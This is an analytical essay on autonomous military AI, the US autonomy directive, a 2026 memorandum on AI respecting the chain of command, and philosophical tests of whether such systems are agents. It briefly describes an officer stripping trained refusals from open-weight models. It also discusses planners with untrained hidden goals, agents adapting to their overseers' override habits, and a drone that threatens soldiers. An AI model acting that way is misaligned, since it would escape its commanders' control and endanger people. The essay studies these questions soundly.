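# Autonomous military AI as an agent, and the reliability of the chain of command

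## How armed forces command, and where AI now stands in that system

Command and control is the military term for the authority to direct forces, and for the people, procedures and communications through which commanders exercise it. It depends on subordinates who receive orders, recognise them as genuine and carry them out. For most of military history those subordinates were all human. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to advise staffs, match targets with weapons and help drones navigate and aim. Some are working towards machines that would take a goal from a commander and work out how to reach it, as a human subordinate might.

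### One order, from headquarters to platoon

Suppose a supply column has to cross a bridge at dawn, and an enemy on the ridge to the north could fire on it. The brigade commander, who leads a few thousand soldiers, tells a battalion to secure the crossing. The battalion commander assigns the ridge to one of his companies, and the company commander sends a platoon of thirty or forty soldiers under a lieutenant. Her order is to hold the ridge from five until nine, so that nobody can fire on the bridge while the column crosses.

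The order travelled down the chain of command, the designated succession of individuals through which authority, direction and control pass. Command, in the narrow sense, is the right to give the order. Under the U.S. Army's doctrine, *Mission Command* (2019), only "a properly designated commander" has that right, so a captain from a neighbouring unit cannot give the lieutenant orders, even with a better plan. Control keeps the action in line with the order afterwards. The lieutenant reports that she is on the ridge, the company commander compares her report with the plan, and he moves his mortars or sends a second platoon if the two differ. An order can be sent over a one-way link, but control also requires reports to come back.

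The half of the order that begins with "so that" is the commander's intent, a short statement of the purpose and desired result, meant to guide subordinates when detailed orders fail or do not arrive. Suppose the lieutenant finds the ridge mined and her radio dead. She cannot carry out the order as written, but she knows its purpose, so she takes a spur half a kilometre east that covers the same approach to the bridge. The Army also wants subordinates to understand the intent of the commander two levels up. If the lieutenant knows that the battalion cares about the column and not the ground, she can work out that the ridge no longer matters once the column has turned back.

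An army that relies on this sort of judgment practises mission command, in which superiors set the aim and the limits and subordinates choose the means. The idea came out of Prussian reforms after Napoleon's victory at Jena, and the German army wrote it into its regulations in 1888. The main argument for it is that nobody at headquarters knows enough, or can decide fast enough, to make every choice in a battle, and the officer on the spot often sees more. Poor communications were another reason, and the US Army's Field Service Regulations of 1905 advised against detailed instructions where an order would take a long time to travel. They told commanders to stress the object and "leave open the means to be employed".

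Mission command requires competent subordinates trained to make independent decisions. It also requires trust in both directions, because the German version expected officers to adapt even when that meant departing from earlier directives. Under U.S. Army doctrine, a commander can delegate authority but remains responsible for how subordinates use it. This account describes how an army wants to work and illustrates it with successes such as the 2003 march on Baghdad, so it is weaker evidence of how often the method succeeds. It was also written with human subordinates in mind.

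### Where AI enters the chain

AI disrupts command least when it advises a headquarters. Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, imagine an infantry company in 2028 whose commander uses small drones, satellites and predictive models of the terrain to find the ground he needs, then sends a platoon to hold it while algorithms assess terrain, readiness and doctrine. The captain still gives the order, so the formal chain of command is unchanged, but a captain who accepts every recommendation has handed over more authority than that formal chain shows. Companies want to go further with AI agents, which are software, usually built on a large language model, that plans and acts over many steps toward a stated goal. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, cites Scale AI, a company whose vision of "agentic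 warfare" has such agents working beside human staff and proposing courses of action to commanders at every level.

A second kind of software sits between headquarters and the weapons and assigns targets and tasks. The best example is Ukraine's battle management system, Delta. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, traces Delta from a digital map that volunteers drew in 2016 to a network that combines drone video, satellite images, acoustic sensors and reports from civilians. Delta also tracks whose drone is where, in a force that flies around 400 types of them. The nearest American equivalent is the Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon made a formal programme in March 2026. CSIS considers it good at intelligence and targeting but poorly suited to running thousands of unmanned vehicles at once. In the example of the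 bridge, mature software of this kind could pick the ridge, choose the platoon and send the task before the company commander had read the map. Humans would then be taking direction from the software as they would from a superior, rather than giving it orders.

Most weapons and vehicles at the front still depend on a continuous radio link to a person. According to CSIS, a single strike by a first-person-view drone, a small drone that a pilot flies through its camera, takes three to six people, and jamming, distance or terrain can make the drone useless. Software that recognises targets or helps with navigation is already routine in Ukraine. It is hard to tell how much further anyone has gone, partly because the word "autonomous" is ambiguous. CSIS says in the same paper that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", but also describes Russia's V2U drone as fully autonomous. Both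 statements may be right if the V2U can find and strike a target alone but cannot plan a whole mission from a goal, so any argument about autonomous weapons needs to define the term.

### The definitions in Directive 3000.09

The United States has had an official definition of autonomous weapon systems since 2012. The current public version is in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09. (The Trump administration also calls the department the Department of War.) The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised system is an autonomous system designed to let operators step in and stop an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous system is meant to engage only individual targets, or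 specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends mainly on who chooses the target, not on the weapon's size, speed or sophistication. Suppose a lieutenant has a loitering munition, a small drone that circles until it dives on a target. If she picks out one truck on the screen and the munition follows it down, the weapon is semi-autonomous, even if it flies and aims itself. If she releases it over a valley to attack whatever armoured vehicles it finds, it is autonomous. If she can watch it and call it off, it is operator-supervised, though that supervision depends on her radio link. Intended use also matters. A homing missile that finds its target after launch still counts as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it likely to detect only the target they chose.

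The phrase "specific target group" is hard to apply in some cases. It covers a particular formation of tanks but not a model of tank. Tan describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The directive does not settle whether the drones may hunt for single tanks that presumably belonged to the formation. If the swarm's attack then violates the law of war, it is unclear how far the commander who approved the original target is responsible.

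Software that assigns targets is also hard to classify. CSIS argues that people read the definition as if it covered only the object that flies, and proposes extending it to any agent that can select and engage targets, including programs that direct other weapons. Tan would keep the existing categories and explain how they apply to new systems. The directive's wording partly supports Tan. It defines an operator as a person, so a drone that attacks a target chosen by a program, with no human selecting it, cannot be semi-autonomous, and the program and drone together appear to be an autonomous weapon system. If a human approves each target, however quickly, the pair is semi-autonomous again. But the directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system. A contractor could argue that these exclusions cover planning software, so CSIS is right that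 the point needs to be settled in writing.

The directive does not ban any of these categories, and the *Defense Primer* (2026) from the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, corrects news reports that US policy prohibits lethal autonomous weapons. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person has to assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate by itself. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that this standard does not require manual control or a human in the loop. Most autonomous systems need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some supervised defences against incoming attacks on ships and bases. The deputy secretary can also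 waive the review for urgent military need. Tan interprets the directive to mean that the US military does not currently authorise offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but he adds that the department has never directly denied deploying them.

For the reliability of command, the most useful entry in the directive's glossary is "failure", which covers any loss of intended function and any inability to perform as intended or designed. Its causes include:

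- human error and faulty interaction between people and machines
- malfunctions and software coding errors
- communications degradation
- cyber-attacks and infiltration of the supply chain
- jamming, which drowns a radio signal in interference, and spoofing, which supplies a false signal that the receiver takes for a real one
- decoys and other enemy countermeasures
- unanticipated situations on the battlefield

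Most of the listed causes of failure are breakdowns or enemy actions. A machine that works exactly as built but pursues something other than what its commander wanted fits the general definition of failure, but is not listed separately. This omission is one of emphasis, since the list is explicitly open-ended and the directive's testing rules call for analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour. The directive's stated aim is to reduce unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still accomplishing the mission, so reducing failure does not mean holding fire. For lost communications, the directive has only a general rule about breaking off an engagement or going back to an operator.

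### The 2026 memorandum and the missing update

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 5 June, gave the secretary of war 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. One purpose of the update is to ensure that the AI systems the military adopts "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". Other provisions call for faster adoption of AI, more testing and contracts that stop vendors from disabling military systems.

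The memorandum defines the chain of command much as it is ordinarily defined, as "the properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority, direction and control, but adds that they do so "to accomplish a lawful objective". AI systems must respect the chain, though the memorandum does not define "respect". The definition does not make AI systems members of the chain, which leaves open whether they are agents in any fuller sense.

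It does define two properties that such systems should have. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Steerability is the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues a given set of objectives. A system can have either property without the other. A drone that has lost its radio link may still be pursuing the objectives its makers gave it, but nobody can monitor or correct it until the link returns. Conversely, an operator may have a perfect link and a working off switch for a system whose objectives nobody has managed to shape. An armed force that expects jamming will have to rely on steerability, which is much harder to check from outside.

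Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, told Breaking Defense that he saw no dramatic break with the Biden administration's policy and that the memorandum emphasized the right things. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the signing to warn about a hasty rewrite of the directive. He asked what would offset the risks if the new version shortened testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. Congress was also drafting its own instructions. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a detailed Senate bill on autonomous weapons, with uncertain prospects, and a less detailed House version that also tells the Pentagon to update the directive.

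The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. The department had published no updated directive by early December, and there seems to be no press report of its release. It may have missed the deadline or issued an update without publishing it. Until a new text appears, outsiders cannot tell whether the definitions have changed, and the 2023 version remains the one to cite.

### Autonomous Warfare Command

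On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for a new Pentagon headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command. It would be the twelfth US combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Combatant commands are joint headquarters that direct forces from several services in a region or for a particular function. A four-star officer would lead the new command. According to Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, its main purpose is to fix an acquisition system that cannot keep up with the technology. Each service would add its own component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

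The Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. Vincent (2026) obtained a memo of 30 November that sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for initial operations (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate the authority he already has if Congress does not act. The approved mission is mainly to build and sustain large numbers of cheap unmanned systems with industry. It does not specify who would give those systems orders in battle, or whether the new commander would be part of that chain of command or only supply the systems.

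### How other countries define autonomy

States have no agreed international definition of lethal autonomous weapons. They have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. Tan names disagreement over the definition as one reason the talks have achieved so little.

China's definition is much narrower than the American one. Its 2018 position paper for those talks listed five features of a lethal autonomous weapon: it is lethal, it acts without human intervention throughout its task, nobody can terminate it once it has started, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns from its surroundings in ways that may exceed human expectations. A weapon with a working abort command would fall outside that definition, so China can support a ban on the weapons it defines as autonomous and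 still build many others that the Pentagon would call autonomous. In a 2022 paper, China explicitly classed weapons with those five features as "unacceptable" and others as acceptable if humans keep control of them.

Britain's 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft contains the most demanding of the three countries' definitions. It described an autonomous system as one capable of "understanding higher-level intent and direction" and of choosing a course of action without depending on human oversight, which is roughly what mission command requires of the lieutenant. By that standard, the loitering munition over the valley is merely automated. Later policy focused on human involvement. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". In 2023 a House of Lords committee complained that the government had no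 working definition of an autonomous weapon system.

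## Whether a capable military AI is an agent

People arguing about whether a military AI is an "agent" often mean different things by the word, just as Britain and the United States have meant different things by "autonomous". One person says a drone is an agent because it hunts by itself, and another says it isn't because nobody could court-martial it. Both are right, because the first is asking whether the drone can act on its own and the second is asking whether it can be held responsible.

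The question of whether a military AI is an agent covers at least four separate questions: whether it acts without intervention, whether it pursues goals, whether it can act for moral reasons, and whether the law can hold it to account. Answering yes to one does not settle the others. A pressure mine acts without intervention but pursues no goals. A guard dog pursues goals but has no idea of right and wrong. A fifteen-year-old soldier can refuse an order because it is cruel, yet the International Criminal Court cannot try anyone who was under eighteen at the time of the crime. Courts can fine a company whether or not it can act for moral reasons.

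Whether a system acts without intervention depends as much on standing orders as on hardware. Tan describes the Altius drones built by Anduril, an American arms company. They can reportedly recognise targets and fly the whole mission, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still decides on each engagement. A different procedure would make them autonomous weapons without any change to the aircraft. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya engaging convoys and retreating troops without a data link. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, which the manufacturer disputes. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, add that a system can perform one function autonomously, such as sorting sensor data, without being autonomous as a whole.

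### Three accounts of pursuing a goal

Goals are harder to establish because nobody can see them, though the philosopher Daniel Dennett thought this was less of a problem than it looks. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) described three ways of predicting what a thing will do. A gunner who works out where a shell will land takes the physical stance and relies on the laws of physics. Someone who sets an alarm clock takes the design stance and relies on what the clock is for. When both are impractical, people take the intentional stance. They treat the thing as rational, work out what it ought to want and what it ought to believe given what it has encountered, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. For example, a player might predict that a chess computer will leave a knight alone because it "knows" that capturing the knight would lose it a rook.

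For Dennett, anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in quantity really does have beliefs, and no separate inspection of its insides is required. He found that the stance works on clams and, "more modestly", on thermostats, and he quoted an electrician who explained lightning by saying that it always wants to find the best way to ground. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposed a "unity condition" that makes the stance harder to justify. Different sights and smells lead an animal to look for food in many different ways, and its goal reveals what those behaviours have in common, which physiology alone would not. A thermostat has one switch and one mechanism that closes it, so talk of its goal adds nothing to the wiring diagram.

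List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, sets a stricter standard. An intentional agent must have states that represent how things are, states that encode how it would like things to be, and the capacity to act on its environment on the basis of both. List accepts that successfully predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as an agent is good evidence that it meets these conditions, but denies that this is what makes it an agent. For example, a drone on a fixed, scripted route might weave like a pilot dodging fire. An enemy could predict its movements for a while by treating it as frightened, but on List's account the enemy would be wrong to think it was. Agents need not be biological. List counts firms, courts and states as agents when nobody can explain their behaviour without attributing goals to them, so a well-run battalion would presumably be an agent too.

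The third account replaces interpretation with experiment. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability *p* = 0.75 and slips the other way the rest of the time. If it heads right, it gets the cheese with probability

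*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70,

and if it heads left, with probability 0.30. Now move the cheese, so that *q* = 0.1. The two numbers swap, and a mouse that has had the chance to learn about the change will head left. Make the ice treacherous instead, with *p* = 0.25, and it will also head left, because it now needs to slip in order to arrive. A rock that happens to block a pipe may do the job perfectly, but it will not grow if someone fits a wider pipe.

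The general procedure gives every variable in a causal model a partner that stands for the rule producing it. An experimenter changes one rule at a time, holds the others fixed and records which of them respond. In the mouse's case, only the rule for choosing a direction responds, so that choice is the decision. To find the goal, the experimenter cuts a variable off from everything downstream of it. If the decision still responds to changes in that variable, the variable is a goal, but if the response disappears, it was only a means to one. For example, a drone might fly to a crossroads because trucks pass there. If the link between the crossroads and the trucks were cut, the drone should stop flying there. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, the procedure recovers the correct diagram of who makes each decision and for what goal.

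The test's weak point is the choice of variables. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that one can draw essentially the same model with or without the partner variables, and that the algorithm finds an agent in only one of the drawings. Kenton and colleagues concede a similar point, that whether a variable counts as a decision or a goal depends on what else the modeller includes, and that a coarser or finer model may change whether the algorithm finds an agent. So the test gives an objective answer only after someone has made a judgment about how to describe the system.

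### A landmine, a gun, a munition, a dog and a planner

The authors did not rule on most of the following cases themselves, so the verdicts come from applying their criteria.

| Case | Acts without intervention | Dennett | List | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Yes | The stance adds nothing | No | No |
| Automatic ship-defence gun | Yes, in automatic mode | Weakly | Arguably | Depends on the model |
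| Loitering munition | Yes, if it finds its own target | Yes, over a narrow range | Yes, a minimal agent | No, once training has ended |
| Mine-detection dog | Between commands | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Language-model planner | Depends on its permissions | Yes | Probably | Yes, for changes it learns about |

A landmine by itself is clearly not an agent. Its fuse responds to weight, and anyone who knows how the fuse works can predict everything the mine will do. Kenton and colleagues point out that a thermostat would not adapt if the heater started to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. The thermostat together with the process that created it therefore counts as an agent, and by the same reasoning so does the mine together with its design office.

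Accounts of agency differ on whether ship-defence guns are agents. The American Phalanx uses radar to track both an incoming missile and its own outgoing rounds, and it adjusts its aim until the two meet. If the barrel is knocked slightly out of line, the gun compensates. An engineer who treats the aim as a rule that the gun keeps revising will count it as an agent, but one who treats the correction as part of a single fixed rule will not. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* criticises this arbitrariness. Under either description, the gun adapts only where its bullets go, and it would keep firing even if shooting down missiles began to endanger the ship.

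According to Tan, Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition, was detecting and attacking enemy radars in the early 1990s. A radar crew who hear one overhead will switch off and try to work out what it will do next, so the intentional stance is useful to them, though the manual would help them predict its behavior better. A newer munition with a trained recognition network can represent the scene and rank targets, which is enough for List to count it as an agent. Kenton and colleagues would disagree, because developers usually freeze a learned policy after training, so it no longer adapts. If the enemy started to move prisoners in the trucks that the munition targets, it would keep attacking them until its developers retrained it. On this account, the agency belongs to the munition and its development process together, and an officer who wants the munition to behave differently may have to go to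 its developers.

The dog passes every test of goal pursuit. If it is rewarded for a different scent, it will search for that one. It can also lie down in the middle of a lane or chase a rabbit.

The planner matters most for command, and a 2022 paper by Kenton and colleagues needs some updating to account for it. They classify humans as agents because humans change their behaviour when they learn that their actions have new consequences, and they note that this information is easy to communicate, for example in ordinary language. The trained policies they contrast with humans cannot be informed this way, but a planner built on a language model can. If someone tells it that the bridge can no longer bear lorries, it will route the column to a ford without any change to its weights. The reasoning for classifying humans as agents therefore also applies to the planner, for any change it learns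 about. If nobody tells it about the bridge and its sensors do not show the damage, it will send the lorries across.

Dennett's test also counts the planner as an agent and is easier to apply, but a commander should be careful with it. Predictions that succeed in exercises support predictions about similar situations, but they are weaker evidence about how the planner will behave on the first day of a war. At that point its internal workings matter, which is List's concern. It is also hard to say whose goal the planner has. An officer wrote the purpose in its instructions, but training may have left it with other goals that no officer wrote.

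Kenton and colleagues also examine a model in which a human can override the agent's choices. The agent's best policy then depends on how the human tends to override it, and an agent that ignored those tendencies would generally do worse at achieving its own goal. Unlike a landmine, a capable AI planner has a policy it can adjust to its commander's habits, so the commander is part of the environment to which it adapts.

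### Acting for moral reasons

None of these tests distinguishes a soldier who holds fire out of mercy from a machine that holds fire because its threat score is low. List draws that distinction with three further conditions for being fit to be held responsible. An entity must be able to judge its own choices as right or wrong and respond to those judgments, have the information it needs to make them, and control which option it takes. Animals do not meet the first condition. He thinks some companies meet all three, because outsiders can challenge them with reasons through their compliance departments and ethics committees. He sees no obstacle in principle to a machine meeting them, although in 2021 he thought no existing machine did.

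He describes two ways to build one. Engineers can write moral norms into the system as constraints, which makes compliance easier to check in advance, but nobody has managed to write the norms down completely. They can also train the system on thousands of examples of good decisions, which may capture human judgment better but is harder to verify.

Language models have made some progress along the second route. An AI planner can explain why a strike would kill too many civilians for the military gain, and revise the plan when an officer disputes its reasoning. List's condition also requires the system to act on its conclusions, and a good explanation does not prove that it will. Annett and Giordano (2025) argue in *The Agentic Database and Military Command* that a system does not justify its recommendation by tracing it back to the data, because moral reasoning involves imagining other courses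 of action and understanding what other people suffer. The point about other courses of action looks weak, since planners are designed to compare them. The point about suffering is stronger, but much harder to test.

Another group of critics would object even to a machine with excellent judgment. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, finds that nearly every critique centers on the idea that these weapons are unacceptable because they are not human. Some critics hold that a decision to kill must be made by someone who can suffer psychologically for it. Heller challenges these arguments. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, oppose autonomous weapons even assuming the weapons would follow the rules of war better than soldiers do. They want to preserve the human choice not to use force when the law allows it. That choice is a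 form of discretion, and the best-known argument for treating AI as a subordinate also depends on discretion.

### Nichols's argument that AI agents are subordinates

Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, starts from the White House memorandum of June 2026. He is a major and a cyber officer in the US Air Force, and he thinks that "use" is the wrong verb for what the Pentagon should be doing with AI agents. The argument runs as follows:

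1. The memorandum calls for military AI that respects the chain of command.
2. Respect requires discretion, meaning the choice to follow a rule or break it.
3. No tool, weapon or capability has the cognition to break rules, but subordinates do.
4. So AI agents that respect the chain are subordinates, and officers should command them.

The second premise takes "respect" in its richest sense. In a thinner sense, a lift respects its weight limit, and a database respects access rights when it rejects a request from somebody without clearance. The memorandum's phrase may mean only that AI systems should take instructions from the right people. Since the memorandum doesn't define "respect", its use of the word cannot support Nichols's argument.

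The third premise is more plausible, provided that breaking a rule means more than malfunctioning. A planner can state a rule of engagement correctly and then propose a plan that violates it, which no rifle can do. But the premise would have to show that anything that can break rules is a subordinate, and the mine-detection dog is a counterexample because it can ignore a command it understands. Nichols mentions these dogs because the Army calls them a specialised detection tool but still assigns dog teams missions and tracks their readiness. However, the handler on the team receives the order and answers for it.

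Nichols's own practice is also in tension with the premise. He runs open-weight Chinese models on home computers and removes the refusals their makers trained into them. He recommends that military engineers do the same, then fine-tune the models on the law of war and test them again before release. Refusal is the most visible form of discretion such a model has, so if discretion makes it a subordinate, removing refusals makes it less of one. Nichols could fairly answer that basic training replaces a recruit's habits with the army's without making the recruit any less a subordinate. But the recruit can still refuse a criminal order, and on Nichols's account the model could do so only if the fine-tuning restored that ability.

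Probasco and Jang (2025), in *Military AI*, offer a rival test, under which a system is more than a tool if it has discretion over goals. An alarm clock that wakes you is a tool, even though it frustrates your wish to sleep, but one that advises you to find a job with a later start is more than that. Their military example is based on the My Lai massacre of 1968, when the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between American soldiers and the villagers they were killing. A drone overhead that told the soldiers they were shooting civilians would be weighing the destruction of the enemy against the protection of non-combatants. Probasco and Jang would call it a coach if the soldiers could ignore it and an enforcer if it threatened to fire on them. Neither is a subordinate, so proving that an AI is more than a tool would not prove that it is subordinate to the officer using it.

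The memorandum's text offers Nichols little support. It defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, and its opening section traces that chain from the democratic process down "to the men and women who carry out the mission". The same section calls AI technologies "those tools". Nichols could reply that the definition covers those *through* whom authority passes, so an AI agent could sit at the very bottom, like a private who takes orders and gives none, without being a link in the succession. But his agents create further agents and give them tasks that no human wrote, and he speaks of an "agentic chain of command". In that arrangement authority passes through machines, which the memorandum's definition does not cover.

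He also cites a draft Senate bill for a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, which the Armed Services Committee approved by 18 votes to nine. This is weak support, because a military can organise a command around equipment without treating the equipment as a subordinate, as the United States does with the lorries in its Transportation Command.

Whether AI agents can work from a commander's intent is an empirical question, and the evidence on both sides is limited. Annett and Giordano wrote in September 2025 that AI systems could not yet interpret intent accurately, but they cited no test of this claim. Nichols reports that he has learned to give intent to dozens of agents in his basement, which search for underpriced computer hardware and continue working when he is out of reach. He admits that only he audits them and that these are not combat conditions. He also acknowledges that AI performance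 is uneven. In the records of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task on all six attempts but failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had completed.

Most of Nichols's recommendations do not depend on his conclusion. He wants officers to certify agents task by task, count them, keep records of every model version and tasking, and begin with pilot units of ten people each that stay away from lethal force. An army can do all of this while regarding the agents as equipment.

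### The proposal to write "any agent" into the definition

CSIS would add the word "agent" to the directive, so that the definition covers an agent "whether embodied in a munition or running as the software that commands one". The main reason is that if the definition covered only munitions, the rules on testing and control would not apply to the software that chose the target. Drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, and CSIS expects the software that assigns them to make lethal decisions soon without an operator in the loop. CSIS also notes that the memorandum describes AI as a stack of technologies and requires AI systems in general to be controllable.

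An example from Kenton and colleagues supports the worry about drawing the boundary in the wrong place. In a common machine learning design, one component, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor only follows the critic's predictions, and the critic is trained only to predict accurately. Together they are trying to influence the world, and a diagram that treats them as one unit shows this, but a modeller who treats the critic as the sole agent will conclude that the system is not. An inspector could make the same mistake with targeting software and the munitions it directs. The software only ranks targets and the munition only goes where it is sent, so a separate review of each might find nothing that both selects and engages targets.

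The word "agent" is a problem because CSIS does not define it. The current wording covers a weapon *system*, which certainly includes a ship-defence gun, but whether the gun is an agent depends on whose account one uses. A manufacturer could cite *Discovering Agents* to argue that a munition with a frozen policy is not an agent and so falls outside the definition. The wording "any system, including software" would cover the targeting layer without making a procurement rule depend on a philosophical dispute.

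CSIS also defines the scope more loosely, as any agent inside the military whose actions can lead to killing or destruction. That would include programs that summarise intelligence reports or schedule fuel deliveries, so the narrower wording, about selecting and engaging targets, is better.

### Ohlin's combatant and Robillard's institution

Soldiers who face a sophisticated autonomous weapon cannot wait for agreement on what an agent is. Jens David Ohlin, a professor of law, argues in *The Combatant's Stance* (2016) that they will have to treat it as a thinking opponent and ascribe mental states to it in order to understand its strategy. A tank crew trying to survive a group of hunting drones will ask what the drones have seen, what they are after and where they expect the tank to go. This is Dennett's intentional stance applied to combat. Ohlin draws no conclusion from it about the machine's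 moral standing. He treats the question of when a machine might be a responsible agent as deeply philosophical, and separate from the more urgent question of when a commander is guilty of what it does.

The philosopher Michael Robillard denies that an autonomous weapon is an agent. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018), he argued that critics of these weapons contradict themselves by claiming both that the machine makes genuine decisions and that it bears no responsibility for them. He instead views an autonomous weapon as an institution in physical form. On this view, people decided in advance how to respond to various situations and built those decisions into a device, which carries them out when it fires.

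Much of this disagreement disappears once the two questions are separated, because Ohlin is writing about prediction and Robillard about responsibility. The tank crew can reason about the drones' goals while believing that the only real decisions were made in an office in another country. The two views conflict only if one adds Dennett's further claim that having beliefs is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way. The crew's success would then show that the drones have beliefs and goals of their own, but not that anyone could blame the drones for what they do.

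List answers Robillard more directly. Parents strongly shape their children, but an adult's decisions are not the parents' decisions. Designers likewise influence what an autonomous system does without making each of its choices, and the more the system works out for itself, the less sense it makes to say that they decided in advance. This reply is strong for a planner that meets a situation nobody foresaw, but very weak for a Harpy, whose makers did decide that it should dive on radars. List also holds that institutions can be agents, and describes a group agent as a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics. Calling the system "only an institution" therefore does not settle the matter in Robillard's favour.

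The causal test gives Robillard some unexpected support. Kenton and colleagues examine a model in which a robot has exactly the same goal as a human but must learn it by watching the human. Their algorithm attributes all the decisions to a single agent. They regard this as an error and hope to correct it, but it fits the intuition that a machine with exactly its commander's goals would be hard to tell apart from an extension of the commander.

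### Whether "subordinates" in the law can include machines

Under the international law doctrine of command responsibility, a military commander is guilty if subordinates under the commander's effective control committed a crime, and the commander knew or should have known about it and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent it or punish the culprits. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions refers to "a subordinate", while the statute of the International Criminal Court refers to "forces". The required knowledge also varies, but under the statute "should have known" is enough for a military commander, which is a much lower standard than for most war crimes.

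That low standard makes the doctrine look attractive for autonomous weapons, since it would cover an officer who never read the test report. But the doctrine fits machines badly because it requires a crime by the subordinate. A crime requires a guilty mind, and the court can try only human beings. The duty to punish makes no sense for a machine either. As Nichols puts it, an agent has no career to end and, in law, no guilty mind. Commanders can disable it or have it retrained, which satisfies the duty to prevent but not the duty to punish. Even if "forces" were read to include robots, as ordinary usage allows, there would still be no crime by a subordinate. Courts are supposed to interpret criminal statutes strictly, so closing this gap would probably take an amendment.

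Command responsibility still applies one level up, to the person who releases the weapon and her commander. If a lieutenant releases a munition that she knows will hit a market, she commits a crime, and her company commander is responsible for failing to stop her. The law on targeting follows the same pattern. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics misunderstand the rule against attacking civilians when they object that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers. The rule binds combatants, so the legal test is whether the person who launched the weapon could expect it to hit lawful targets in that place.

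Ohlin thinks that prosecutors do not need the doctrine. After the Second World War, courts had to deal with people who committed murder through organisations, and lawyers at the time already spoke of cogs and machines. Adolf Eichmann claimed to be a cog in the Nazi state, but the Israeli court that tried him found that he had driven the machine. The German jurist Claus Roxin turned this into a theory of indirect perpetration, under which a person who controls an organised apparatus of power is guilty of the crimes it commits. Older law had accepted that someone could commit a crime through another person only if that person was innocent, such as a child or a deceived servant, but international criminal law dropped that restriction. Ohlin concludes that a commander who commits a crime through a machine is guilty whether the machine is a mere weapon or a culpable agent.

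I find no gap in that logic, but it depends on control.

Roxin had in mind organisations whose members carry out orders almost automatically. A machine that does exactly what its commander wants fits this well, but the machines that worry people are those that interpret a broad intent in a way nobody expected, and they fit it much less well.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow built an argument on that worry in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that the more autonomous a weapon becomes, the less fair it is to blame its programmers or the officer who ordered its use, because they did not control what it did. Nobody can blame the machine either, since nobody can punish it. List quotes his conclusion that deployment would be "unfair either to potential casualties" or to the officer who takes the blame. Sparrow opposed the weapons because he thought a just war requires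 somebody who can answer for each death.

List uses the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition of such a gap. A gap exists when a minimal agent does something, nobody else is fully responsible for it, and a human who had done the same thing would have been. Such gaps existed before AI. Almost two hundred people died when the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel in 1987. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, yet the courts held no individual responsible to a degree that matched the harm.

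The usual military reply is that the commander who deploys the machine is accountable for everything it does. Nichols argues that commanders delegate tasks to the agents but remain accountable for how those tasks are carried out. Annett and Giordano divide accountability among designers, commanders and supervisors in the field, but they also insist that a human is accountable at every level.

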